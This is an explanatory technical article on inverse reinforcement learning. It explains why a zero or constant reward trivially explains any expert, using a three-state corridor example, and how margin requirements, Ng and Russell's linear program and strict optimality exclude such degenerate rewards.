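# Margin requirements and strict optimality as guards against zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning

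## Why does a reward of zero always explain the expert's behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an expert, such as a human driver or a mouse in a maze, assumes that the expert acts optimally, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal.

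The inverse reinforcement learning problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell suggested that a solution could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify directly. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave the problem its standard mathematical form.

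Ng and Russell wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from a demonstration, and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They identified degeneracy as the main obstacle to both, meaning that for any observed behaviour, a large set of reward functions makes it optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every behaviour then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal, including the expert's. An inverse method therefore needs a way to exclude the zero reward, usually by requiring the expert to do strictly better than the alternatives or to beat them by a stated margin.

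### States, policies and values

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(i) for being in state i, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

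In one example, an agent moves along a corridor with three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. It can go left or right, one state at a time, and it stays where it is if it goes left in state 0 or right in state 2. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert always goes right. The observer knows all of this but not the three rewards r0, r1 and r2.

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent expects to collect starting from that state, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The expert stays in state 2 once it gets there, so state 2 has value 10r2. From state 1 the expert collects r1 and then enters state 2, so state 1 has value r1 + 0.9 × 10r2 = r1 + 9r2. State 0 has value r0 + 0.9(r1 + 9r2) = r0 + 0.9r1 + 8.1r2.

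This version of the problem standardly makes three simplifying assumptions: the reward depends only on the state, not on the action; the observer knows the transition probabilities; and the observer sees the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states it rarely visits, rather than a few recorded trajectories. Each assumption makes the observer's task easier, but a reward of zero still explains the expert's behaviour.

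### The condition for the expert to be optimal

Without loss of generality, we call the expert's action a1 in every state, relabelling the actions state by state if the expert's choice varies. P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and its row P_a(i) lists the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state i. R is the column vector of rewards, and V is the column vector of the expert's values.

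The derivation takes three steps, and Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set them out in much this form. First, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

V = R + γP_a1 V

Moving the last term to the left and inverting gives

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_a1 + (γP_a1)² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an expert who starts in state i. In the corridor the rows are (1, 0.9, 8.1), (0, 1, 9) and (0, 0, 10), which are the coefficients in the three values above.

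Second, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. Suppose the agent takes some other action a in state i and then goes back to following the expert. It collects R(i) either way, so the comparison depends only on the next state, and the departure does not pay when

P_a1(i)V ≥ P_a(i)V

If no single departure from the expert's behaviour benefits the agent, a series of departures doesn't either. When a plan departs from the expert for some number of steps and then follows it, the last departure brings no gain, so the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The same argument then applies to the departure before it, and so on back to the start. Plans that depart forever do no better, because discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing.

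Third, substitute the expression for V:

(P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every state i and every alternative action a

This is the central theorem of Ng and Russell's paper. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) abbreviates everything to the left of R as F_ai, a row vector with one entry per state, so the condition becomes F_ai R ≥ 0. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) such inequalities. F_ai R is the expert's margin over action a in state i, which is the expected next-state value of the expert's action minus that of a. F_ai contains no rewards, so an observer can compute it from the transitions, the discount factor and the expert's policy alone.

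In the corridor there is one alternative action, left, and so one inequality per state. In state 0, going right leads to state 1 and going left leads back to state 0, so the margin is the value of state 1 minus the value of state 0:

- State 0: 0.1r1 + 0.9r2 − r0 ≥ 0
- State 1: 1.9r2 − 0.9r1 − r0 ≥ 0
- State 2: r2 − r1 ≥ 0

The margin in state 1 is the sum of the margins in states 0 and 2. Going right from state 1 leads to state 2 and going left leads to state 0, and the difference in value between states 2 and 0 is the difference between states 2 and 1 plus the difference between states 1 and 0. The inequality for state 1 therefore adds no condition for optimality beyond the other two. By watching the expert, the observer learns that state 2 is worth at least as much per visit as state 1, and that state 0 is worth no more than a weighted average of states 1 and 2, with nine tenths of the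 weight on state 2.

Here are the margins for a few candidate rewards.

| Reward (r0, r1, r2) | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Is the expert optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | Yes |
| (5, 5, 6) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | No |

The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both satisfy the inequalities, which give no basis for choosing between them. Only the first matches the explanation most people would give for an agent that always heads right, which is that it wants to get to the right-hand end.

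### The shape of the solution set

A reward of zero satisfies every inequality because each one requires only that F_ai times the reward vector be at least 0, and F_ai times the zero vector is 0. This is true whatever F_ai is, so it holds for any expert and environment.

The same feature makes the set of solutions a convex cone, which is a set that contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two of them. If R satisfies the inequalities and α is a positive number, then F_ai(αR) = α(F_ai R) ≥ 0, so αR satisfies them too. The sum of two solutions also satisfies them. Because the inequalities allow equality, the set is also closed, meaning that the limit of a sequence of solutions is itself a solution. This gives a second reason why zero is a solution. Repeatedly halving any reward that explains the expert produces a sequence of rewards that explain the expert equally well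 and converge to zero.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, derive the cone differently. They describe a policy by its occupancy, the normalised discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. The total reward of a policy is then, up to a constant factor, the dot product of the reward and occupancy vectors. The occupancies of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the expert is optimal when no point of the polytope lies further in the direction of the reward than the expert's own point. The rewards with this property make up the normal cone at that point. In the corridor, the reward ignores actions, so state occupancies are enough. An expert starting in state 0 has state occupancy (0.1, 0.09, 0.81), and an agent that always goes left has (1, 0, 0). The difference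 is (−0.9, 0.09, 0.81), which is 0.9 times the vector F_ai for state 0, so the two descriptions give the same constraint. The zero vector is always in the normal cone because it points in no direction, so no policy lies further along it than the expert.

More data does not rule out the zero reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who can place the same agent in a series of environments and watch it behave optimally in each. Each environment adds inequalities, and the surviving rewards are those that satisfy all of them. This can narrow the candidates a great deal, and Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory permits. But every inequality has zero on its right-hand side, so the zero reward always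 satisfies them all.

### Constant rewards

Adding the condition that R is not zero is almost useless as a guard. It removes a single point from the cone but leaves the points around it, so a reward of one millionth in state 2 and zero elsewhere still passes. The more serious problem is that other rewards besides zero also make every policy optimal.

Take a reward of c in every state. Each row of a transition matrix sums to 1, so the expert's value is c/(1 − γ) in every state, whatever the expert does. The margin is then

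(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) × (a column with c/(1 − γ) in every entry) = c/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0

The entries of F_ai must therefore sum to zero in any MDP and for any expert. In the corridor, for example, the coefficients satisfy −1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 0. The agent gets a constant reward whatever it chooses, so the reward does not affect those choices.

Amin and Singh prove the stronger result that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding the same constant to every state's reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same states. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (5, 5, 6) are equivalent in this sense, and so are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Amin and Singh suggest a standard form in which the lowest state reward is 0 and the highest is 1. A constant reward cannot take this form because its lowest and highest values are equal, so they represent all constant rewards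 by zero.

A reward is degenerate when every policy is optimal under it. R is degenerate exactly when both R and −R satisfy the inequalities that define the cone, because then every margin must be 0 and no action in any state is better than another. In the corridor, only constant rewards are degenerate, because a margin of 0 in state 2 forces r1 = r2, and a margin of 0 in state 0 then forces r0 to equal them both. In other environments, a degenerate reward can differ between two states that are interchangeable as far as the agent's choices go, for example because chance alone decides which of them the agent enters.

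The distinction between zero and constant rewards is easy to overlook. Komanduru and Honorio note that R = 0 makes every policy optimal and "is not of practical use". They then require R ≠ 0 and describe a class of problems in which no nonzero reward makes the expert optimal. Taken literally, this class is empty, because a reward of 1 in every state is nonzero and satisfies every inequality with equality. The classification makes sense only if constant rewards are excluded too.

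Fixing the size of the reward has the same problem. Kim and colleagues require the entries of the reward to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which excludes zero. They observe that a uniform reward still meets these constraints, and that a solver may return it, depending on the objective or on how the solver breaks ties. In the corridor, the uniform reward is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

One fair objection to excluding such rewards is that the expert may really be indifferent and go right for no reason. Zero is then the correct answer, and a method that excludes it will attribute a motive to the expert that does not exist. Amin and Singh accept this error. An indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do, so an observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell the two apart. A method guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to classify every agent as indifferent,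 and would be wrong about every agent with a goal. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it recovers non-constant rewards, whatever it returns when the true reward is constant. This seems the right trade-off for most purposes, but it means that the observer assumes the reward is not zero rather than learning this from the expert's behaviour.

### What a degenerate reward fails to do

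People want the expert's reward for several reasons, and a degenerate reward serves none of them.

The simplest problem with a zero reward is that it doesn't help predict what the expert will do. The corridor has eight deterministic policies, since there are two choices in each of three states. Under (0, 0, 1), only the expert's policy is optimal in every state. Under (0, 0, 0), all eight are, so an observer has no reason to expect the next move to be right rather than left. Zero would also explain an expert that kept walking into the left-hand wall. This matters most where the reward is the object of study. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) lists scientific inquiry and the modelling of human and animal behaviour among the main motivations for the field, and it also adds a constraint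 to avoid trivial solutions.

The reason most often given for inferring a reward instead of copying the behaviour is that a reward transfers to new environments. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1) and the corridor is changed so that going left from state 0 leads straight to state 2. An agent that has copied the expert still goes right, reaches state 2 in two steps, and collects 8.1. An agent that has learned the true reward goes left and collects 9. An agent that has learned a reward of zero has no reason to prefer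 either direction.

Training a new agent fails for the same reason. If a reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward of zero at every step, whatever policy it starts with is already optimal. The agent could end up always going left. If it starts from state 0 in the original corridor, it then never leaves that state and collects 0 under the reward (0, 0, 1), while the expert collects 8.1. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes rewards like r = 0 as theoretically feasible but undesirable in practice, because they fail to separate the expert's policy from others.

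This is also a practical concern. Zhu and colleagues discuss experiments in which an animal pursues a series of subgoals, so its recorded actions conflict when treated as a single policy. They warn that solving for one reward in such a case is likely to return r = 0, even though they use Ng and Russell's optimization program, which explicitly favours rewards that distinguish the expert's behaviour from alternatives.

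Every margin F_ai R is 0 for a zero reward and for any other constant reward. Requiring every margin to be strictly positive therefore excludes them all, provided some reward can meet the requirement. A condition on the reward vector alone, such as R ≠ 0 or a fixed total, can exclude zero and still admit a constant. Ng and Russell instead kept the weak inequalities and chose, from the rewards that satisfy them, one that makes the margins large, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards to keep the reward simple.

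## How does Ng and Russell's linear program exclude zero, and when does its penalty bring zero back?

Ng and Russell turned the choice among rewards into an optimisation problem. In each state, the expert's margin over the best alternative is the smallest of the margins F_ai R across all the alternative actions a. The program adds these margins up over the states, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and looks for the reward vector R that makes the result as large as possible:

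maximise Σ_i min_a F_ai R − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F_ai R ≥ 0 for every state i and every alternative action a

and −R_max ≤ R(i) ≤ R_max for every state i

‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The observer picks the penalty weight λ ≥ 0 and the bound R_max in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, 2012) restates the program in this form.

Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, presents the program as a series of fixes. The optimality constraints alone admit R = 0, so Ng and Russell add an objective that favours large margins. Any reward that separates the expert from the alternatives then scores higher than a zero or constant one. Because margins grow with the reward, the bound R_max is needed to keep the objective finite. The penalty then favours a sparse reward, meaning one with few nonzero entries. It subtracts λ for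 every unit of reward in any state, so an entry that adds less than λ per unit to the margins is usually set to exactly zero.

The penalty also breaks ties between rewards with equal margins. In the corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (5, 5, 6) have the same margins, which sum to 3.8. Their L1 norms are 1 and 16, so the first scores higher for any positive λ.

With three or more actions, taking the minimum over alternatives means that the objective doesn't increase when a reward makes a terrible action worse but leaves the second-best action close behind the expert's. Parr's slides sum the margins over all the alternatives instead, so that change does increase the objective. With two actions, as in the corridor, the two versions are the same.

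Neither a minimum nor an absolute value is linear, but a standard device turns the problem into a linear program, which solvers can handle quickly and exactly. Each state gets a variable t_i that must be no larger than any of the margins in that state, and a variable u_i that must be at least R(i) and at least −R(i). The program then maximises Σ t_i − λ Σ u_i. At the optimum, each t_i equals the smallest margin and each u_i equals the absolute reward. Zhu and colleagues use this device for the margins and write the program in about thirty lines of CVXPY, a Python library for convex optimisation. They value convexity because it makes results reproducible, whereas most other inverse methods search for a local optimum and may give different answers on different runs.

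The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* accurately calls these criteria "natural heuristics", since optimal behaviour implies only the weak inequalities. An expert who slightly prefers going right acts exactly like one who strongly prefers it, so nothing in the behaviour shows that the true reward has large margins or few nonzero entries. The observer chooses to favour rewards with these properties. As The Gradient notes, Ng and Russell accepted that other useful heuristics may exist.

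### Why the answer is either zero or touches the bound

Write f(R) for the objective. Multiplying R by a positive number α multiplies every margin, and the L1 norm, by α. Therefore

f(αR) = αf(R)

The optimality constraints define a cone, so αR satisfies them whenever R does. Only the bound limits how far R can grow.

If some reward satisfies the constraints and has a positive objective, then any optimal reward has at least one entry equal to R_max or −R_max. This is because a reward with a positive objective and all entries smaller than R_max in absolute value can be multiplied by a number slightly above 1, which keeps it within the bound and raises the objective. If no permitted reward has a positive objective, zero is optimal, since its objective is 0.

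The bound R_max therefore sets only the scale of the reward. Changing it from 1 to 100 multiplies the answer by 100 and changes nothing else, which is why Zhu and colleagues tell users to assign it any positive number. The penalty weight λ determines whether the solution is nonzero.

The argument also shows that the program excludes nonzero constant rewards. When the best objective value is positive, the summed margin must be positive too, since the penalty can only reduce the objective. At least one state then has a positive margin, which is impossible under a constant reward.

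### The corridor under different penalties

Adding the three margins of the corridor and setting R_max = 1 gives the objective

3.8r2 − 1.8r1 − 2r0 − λ(|r0| + |r1| + |r2|)

Without the optimality constraints, the program can choose each reward separately. Setting r2 to 1 adds 3.8 − λ to the objective, setting r0 to −1 adds 2 − λ, and setting r1 to −1 adds 1.8 − λ. These changes raise the objective when λ is below 3.8, 2, and 1.8, respectively. The resulting rewards all satisfy the optimality constraints, so they also solve the full program.

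| Penalty weight λ | Recovered reward (r0, r1, r2) | Summed margin | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | 7.6 | 7.6 − 3λ |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 5.8 | 5.8 − 2λ |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.8 | 3.8 − λ |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

At each of the three breakpoints, the solutions on either side are both optimal. Everywhere else the solution is unique and doesn't change with small changes in λ. At λ = 3.79 state 2 still has the full reward of 1, and at λ = 3.81 every state has a reward of 0. Vaidyanath, in a review also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes this jump as a phase transition. The objective, however, falls smoothly to 0 as λ approaches 3.8.

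All three nonzero answers make the expert's policy the only optimal one, so the observer cannot choose between them from the expert's behaviour. Two of them, (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), represent the same preferences, because doubling the first and subtracting 1 from every entry gives the second. Both give states 0 and 1 the same reward and state 2 a higher one. Under (−1, 0, 1), the reward for state 1 is halfway between those for states 0 and 2. Which preferences the observer infers depends on λ. A true reward of (0, 0.8, 1) also makes the expert optimal, but no row of the table matches it, even after rescaling and adding a constant.

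No value of λ is safe in general, because the breakpoints also depend on the environment. For a general discount factor γ, the coefficient of r2 in the corridor is 2(1 + γ), so the zero reward comes back at λ = 3.8 when γ is 0.9 and at λ = 3 when γ is 0.5. With λ = 3.5, the program recovers (0, 0, 1) from the expert with γ = 0.9 and zero from the expert with γ = 0.5, although both always go right.

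### Ties behind a positive total

The objective sums the margins, so a large margin in one state can make up for a margin of 0 in another. Every state in the table above has a positive margin, but a different expert in the same corridor shows that this is not guaranteed.

Suppose that the expert goes left in state 0, and so stays there, but goes right in states 1 and 2. The values are 10r0 for state 0, r1 + 9r2 for state 1 and 10r2 for state 2, and the margins are

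- State 0: 10r0 − r1 − 9r2
- State 1: 10r2 − 10r0
- State 2: r2 − r1

The margins sum to 2r2 − 2r1. The reward r0 cancels because raising it makes staying in state 0 more attractive and leaving state 1 for state 2 less attractive by the same amount. With λ = 1 and R_max = 1, the program returns (0.8, −1, 1), whose margins are 0, 2 and 2. Under this reward, staying in state 0 and walking to state 2 are both worth 8, so an agent trained on it could do either, even though the expert never leaves state 0.

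The reward (0.9, −1, 1) is better because its margins are 1, 1 and 2, which make the expert's policy the only optimal one. The margins still add up to 4, but the L1 norm is larger by 0.1, so the program does not select this reward. It makes the same kind of choice at every positive λ below 2, the value at which zero becomes optimal. The sparsity penalty has nothing to do with explaining the expert, yet it breaks the tie in favour of the worse explanation. Requiring a minimum margin in every state, as Komanduru and Honorio later did, prevents this.

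### The critical penalty

The scaling property gives an exact formula for the point at which zero returns. Let m(R) be the summed margin of R. Any nonzero reward can be written as its L1 norm times a reward of norm 1, so

f(R) = ‖R‖₁ × (m(R/‖R‖₁) − λ)

The sign of the objective depends only on whether the summed margin per unit of reward exceeds λ. The critical penalty λ0 is therefore

λ0 = the largest value of m(R) over all rewards R that satisfy the optimality constraints and have ‖R‖₁ = 1

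When λ is below λ0, the reward that attains this maximum has a positive objective, and the program returns a reward that reaches the bound. When λ is above λ0, every nonzero reward has a negative objective, so zero is the only optimal solution. When λ equals λ0, zero ties with at least one nonzero reward, and the solver may return either.

In the corridor with the original expert, one unit of reward produces the largest margin when all of it goes to state 2, so λ0, the largest margin per unit of reward, is 3.8. Spreading the same unit over two or three states produces a smaller margin. When λ, the penalty per unit of reward, is greater than λ0, the penalty on any nonzero reward exceeds the margin it produces, so the program returns zero.

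λ0 can also be 0, in which case any positive penalty returns zero. This happens when only degenerate rewards satisfy the constraints, as they may when demonstrations conflict. It also happens when every state has an alternative action with exactly the same effect as the expert's. The best alternative then always ties with the expert, so every reward has a summed margin of 0, including the true one. Adding a third action to the corridor that duplicates "right" would have this result. The observer can avoid it by merging duplicate actions before running the program.

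### Finding the threshold

Fischer says that Ng and Russell recommended setting λ just below the threshold λ0, because that gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for λ0 and a procedure for finding it.

Their formula starts from J(r), the negative of the summed margin. If J has a single slope at r = 0, the threshold is the largest absolute entry of that slope. If J has a kink there, as it usually does with three or more actions, each possible slope has its own largest absolute entry, and the threshold is the smallest of these. For the original expert in the corridor, the slope is (2, 1.8, −3.8), so the formula correctly gives 3.8.

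The formula omits the optimality constraints, so it gives the largest summed margin over all rewards of L1 norm 1, including those under which the expert makes mistakes in some states. Because this set contains every reward of that norm that satisfies the constraints, the formula's value is at least λ0. Zhu and colleagues prove that zero is optimal whenever λ is at or above this value. They do not prove that a nonzero reward is optimal whenever λ is below it.

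The formula's threshold can be far above the λ at which zero returns. For the expert who stays in state 0, with only nonnegative rewards allowed, as in the tuning code of Zhu and colleagues, the slope of J is (0, 2, −2), so the formula gives 2. That value comes from the reward (0, 0, 1), under which the expert should leave state 0 and walk to state 2. To keep the expert optimal, the program must also assign at least 0.9 to state 0 for each unit it assigns to state 2. The reward that does this with the smallest penalty is (0.9, 0, 1), whose objective is 2 − 1.9λ, so zero returns at about λ = 1.05. An observer who trusted the formula and set λ to 1.9 would get a reward of zero.

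The recommended procedure avoids this trap because it solves the full program each time. It is a bisection, a search that halves an interval at every step:

1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for λ, and solve the program at the midpoint.
2. If the best objective is within a millionth of 0, treat the answer as zero and make the midpoint the new upper limit.
3. Otherwise, if the interval is already narrow enough, stop and keep the current λ and reward. If it is still too wide, make the midpoint the new lower limit.
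4. Repeat from the new midpoint.

In the example just given, bisecting between 0 and 4 gives a zero reward at λ = 2, a nonzero reward at 1 and zero again at 1.5, and the interval narrows toward 1.05. The test for zero has to check whether the objective is within a small tolerance of 0, since numerical solvers rarely return exactly 0.

Bisection reliably finds the global threshold, but a λ just below it can still bring zero back in part of the environment. Suppose the environment also contains a second corridor with only two states, the agent can't move between the corridors, and the expert always goes right in both. The margin in each of the second corridor's states is the right-hand reward minus the left-hand reward, so a unit of reward there adds at most 2 to the summed margin. In the three-state corridor it can still add 3.8, so λ0 for the combined environment is 3.8. At λ = 3.7, the program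 returns (0, 0, 1) for the long corridor and (0, 0) for the short one. The recovered reward is nonzero and passes the bisection test, but it doesn't explain any of the expert's behavior in the short corridor. Choosing λ for maximum sparsity makes this more likely, because it keeps only the states where reward adds the most margin. An observer who cares about the whole environment should check the margin in each state and lower λ if too many are 0.

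### Results on grids

Ng and Russell first tested the program on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left square, and the true reward is 1 in the top-right square and 0 elsewhere. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but with a 30% chance it moves in a random direction instead. The program receives the optimal policy and the transition probabilities and has to recover the reward. Shaz-5's public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, reproduces the set-up with an absorbing goal square, where the agent stays once it arrives. Ng and Russell's plots, which The Gradient reprints, show the recovered reward becoming simpler as λ rises, consistent with the corridor table. The test suits the penalty well because the true reward has a single nonzero entry.

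Zhu and colleagues ran the same program on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, including staying put, and a 10% chance of a random move. With λ set to 2 and R_max to 100, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of states.

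A cosine similarity of 0.85 is hard to judge without a baseline. Zhu and colleagues expect a random reward to score around 0, which is right if its entries are centred on zero. But two long vectors whose entries are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so 0.85 would be much less impressive if neither reward had negative entries.

The 94% is more puzzling, because the constraints require the expert's action to be optimal in every state under the recovered reward. Apart from rounding errors in the solver, the roughly 15 states that don't match must be ties, where the planner picked a different, equally good action. Some of these ties may also exist under the true reward. Others may be like the tie in state 0 of the corridor, which the program created by maximising a total.

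### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

A table with one reward per state is impossible when the state is, say, the position and speed of a car. Ng and Russell's second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features,

R(s) = α1φ1(s) + α2φ2(s) + … + αdφd(s)

and looks for the weights α. The value of the expert's policy is then the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature were the reward, so the problem remains linear. The program checks the expert's margin only at a finite sample of states, since it can't check infinitely many.

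Restricting the reward to a few features can make zero the only solution again. Suppose the only feature in the corridor marks state 1, so the reward must be (0, α, 0). The original expert's margins are then 0.1α, −0.9α and −α. The margin in state 0 is nonnegative only if α ≥ 0, and the margin in state 2 only if α ≤ 0, so α must be 0. Ng and Russell therefore replaced the optimality constraints with a penalty for violating them. A positive margin x counts as x, a negative margin x counts as 2x, and the program maximises the total over the sampled states, with every weight between −1 and 1. Fischer notes that they chose the factor of 2 heuristically.

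In this example, α = −1 gives margins of −0.1, 0.9 and 1, for a total of −0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.7, so the program returns (0, −1, 0). The relaxed version excludes zero, but only by returning a reward under which the expert makes a mistake. An agent that starts in state 0 and is trained on (0, −1, 0) stays there to avoid state 1, while the expert walks to the right-hand end. The scaling argument still applies, because doubling the weights doubles every gain and every loss. Zero is a solution again whenever the losses equal or exceed the gains for every choice of weights. This version has no λ, so the observer can't bring zero back by setting λ too high.

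Ng and Russell tested linear rewards of this kind on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. According to the slides *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship*, the features were 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves. In one task the reward was -1 per step until the car reached the top of the hill, and in another it was 1 in a goal area at the bottom of the valley. Fischer judges the recovered reward very close to the true one.

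The third algorithm handles the case in which the observer has recorded trajectories instead of the expert's full policy. It compares whole policies rather than single actions, so the margin is now the difference in total discounted reward from the start state. The observer needs a simulator and a planner that can find an optimal policy for any given reward. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Estimate the discounted total of each feature along the expert's trajectories, and do the same for a randomly chosen policy by simulating it.
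2. Find the weights that maximise the sum of the expert's margins over the policies collected so far, again counting negative margins double and keeping every weight between −1 and 1.
3. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, estimate its feature totals, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward is satisfactory.

In the corridor, the result depends heavily on which policies are in the collection. Let each state have its own feature, start the agent in state 0, and let the first comparison policy always go left. The original expert's margin over it is −9r0 + 0.9r1 + 8.1r2, so the program returns (−1, 1, 1). States 1 and 2 then have the same reward, and the expert's policy ties with one that shuttles between them. If the planner returns the shuttling policy, the next round gives (−1, −1, 1), under which only the expert's policy is optimal. If it returns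 the expert's policy, the new margin is 0 for every reward, and the next round gives (−1, 1, 1) again. The algorithm excludes zero from the first round onwards, but it separates the expert only from policies it happens to have tried. Parr calls this algorithm an important first step, though not a very practical or efficient one.

Ng and Russell tested the method on a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in some direction, with noise of up to 0.1 along each axis, and the true reward is 1 in a small square in the top-right corner. With a 15 × 15 array of bell-shaped features and 5,000 simulated trajectories of 30 steps for each policy, the optimal policy for the recovered reward disagreed with the true optimal policy 3% to 10% of the time. But the two policies did not differ significantly in quality under the true reward, so they must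 have disagreed mostly where the choice of action hardly mattered.

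## What does strict optimality add to weak optimality?

Ng and Russell's program adds up the margins, so it can return a reward under which the expert ties with an alternative in some state. Strict optimality forbids ties in each state separately. It requires

F_ai R > 0, for every state i and every alternative action a

Strict optimality excludes every reward under which another action ties with the expert's in some state, including zero and constant rewards. For the corridor expert who always goes right, it requires r2 > r1 and 0.1r1 + 0.9r2 > r0. The reward (0, 1, 1) has margins of 1, 1 and 0, so it makes the expert weakly but not strictly optimal.

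The strict inequalities hold exactly when the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Komanduru and Honorio state one direction of this without proof. If every margin is positive, the expert's policy is optimal, so V gives the highest value available in each state, and any optimal policy must have the same values. Such a policy must choose an action with the highest expected next-state value in every state, and only the expert's action has it. Conversely, if some action ties with the expert's in state i, a policy that takes this action in state i and follows the expert everywhere else has the same values as the expert's policy, so it is optimal too.

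A tie in the recovered reward can make an agent perform much worse than the expert. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1) and the observer recovers (0, 1, 1). States 1 and 2 have the same recovered reward, so an agent trained on it may alternate between them forever. Starting from state 0, it collects 0.81/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.3, under the true reward, while the expert collects 8.1. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward that doesn't single out the expert's policy can be useless for replicating that policy. Weak optimality is still used to define the task. Lazzati and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, for example, require only that the reward make the expert's policy optimal.

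### From "more than 0" to "at least 1"

Strictness narrows the set of rewards but doesn't determine a unique reward. Every positive multiple of a strict reward is also strict, and so is every reward close enough to it. Zero is therefore on the boundary of the set but not in it, and there is no smallest strict reward. Linear programming solvers accept only weak inequalities, so an observer who asks one for the smallest reward has to write ≥ 0 instead of > 0, and the solver returns zero.

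Rescaling solves this. With finitely many states and actions, one of the margins is the smallest. If the reward is strict, that smallest margin is a positive number m, and dividing the reward by m makes every margin at least 1. The condition

F_ai R ≥ 1, for every state i and every alternative action a

is therefore attainable exactly when strict optimality is, and every strict reward has a multiple that meets it. The number 1 only fixes the unit in which the observer measures reward. (With infinitely many states this can fail, because the margins may shrink towards 0 without any of them being the smallest.)

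The new condition also keeps the reward at least a minimum distance from zero. The product F_ai R can't exceed the largest absolute entry of F_ai times the L1 norm of R. In state 2 of the corridor, F_ai is (0, −1, 1), whose largest absolute entry is 1, so a margin of 1 there requires an L1 norm of at least 1.

### Three regimes

Whether any reward can meet the condition depends on the environment and the expert. Komanduru and Honorio treat each vector F_ai as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward R defines a hyperplane through the origin, made up of the points whose dot product with R is 0. The expert is optimal under R when every F_ai lies on the hyperplane or on its positive side, and strictly optimal when every F_ai lies on the positive side.

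They then classify problems by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex body containing them. If the origin is inside the hull, they conclude that no nonzero reward makes the expert optimal. If it is on the boundary, some nonzero reward makes the expert optimal, but none makes it strictly optimal. If it is outside the hull, infinitely many rewards make the expert strictly optimal. They assume that no F_ai is zero, which rules out alternatives that have the same effect as the expert's action.

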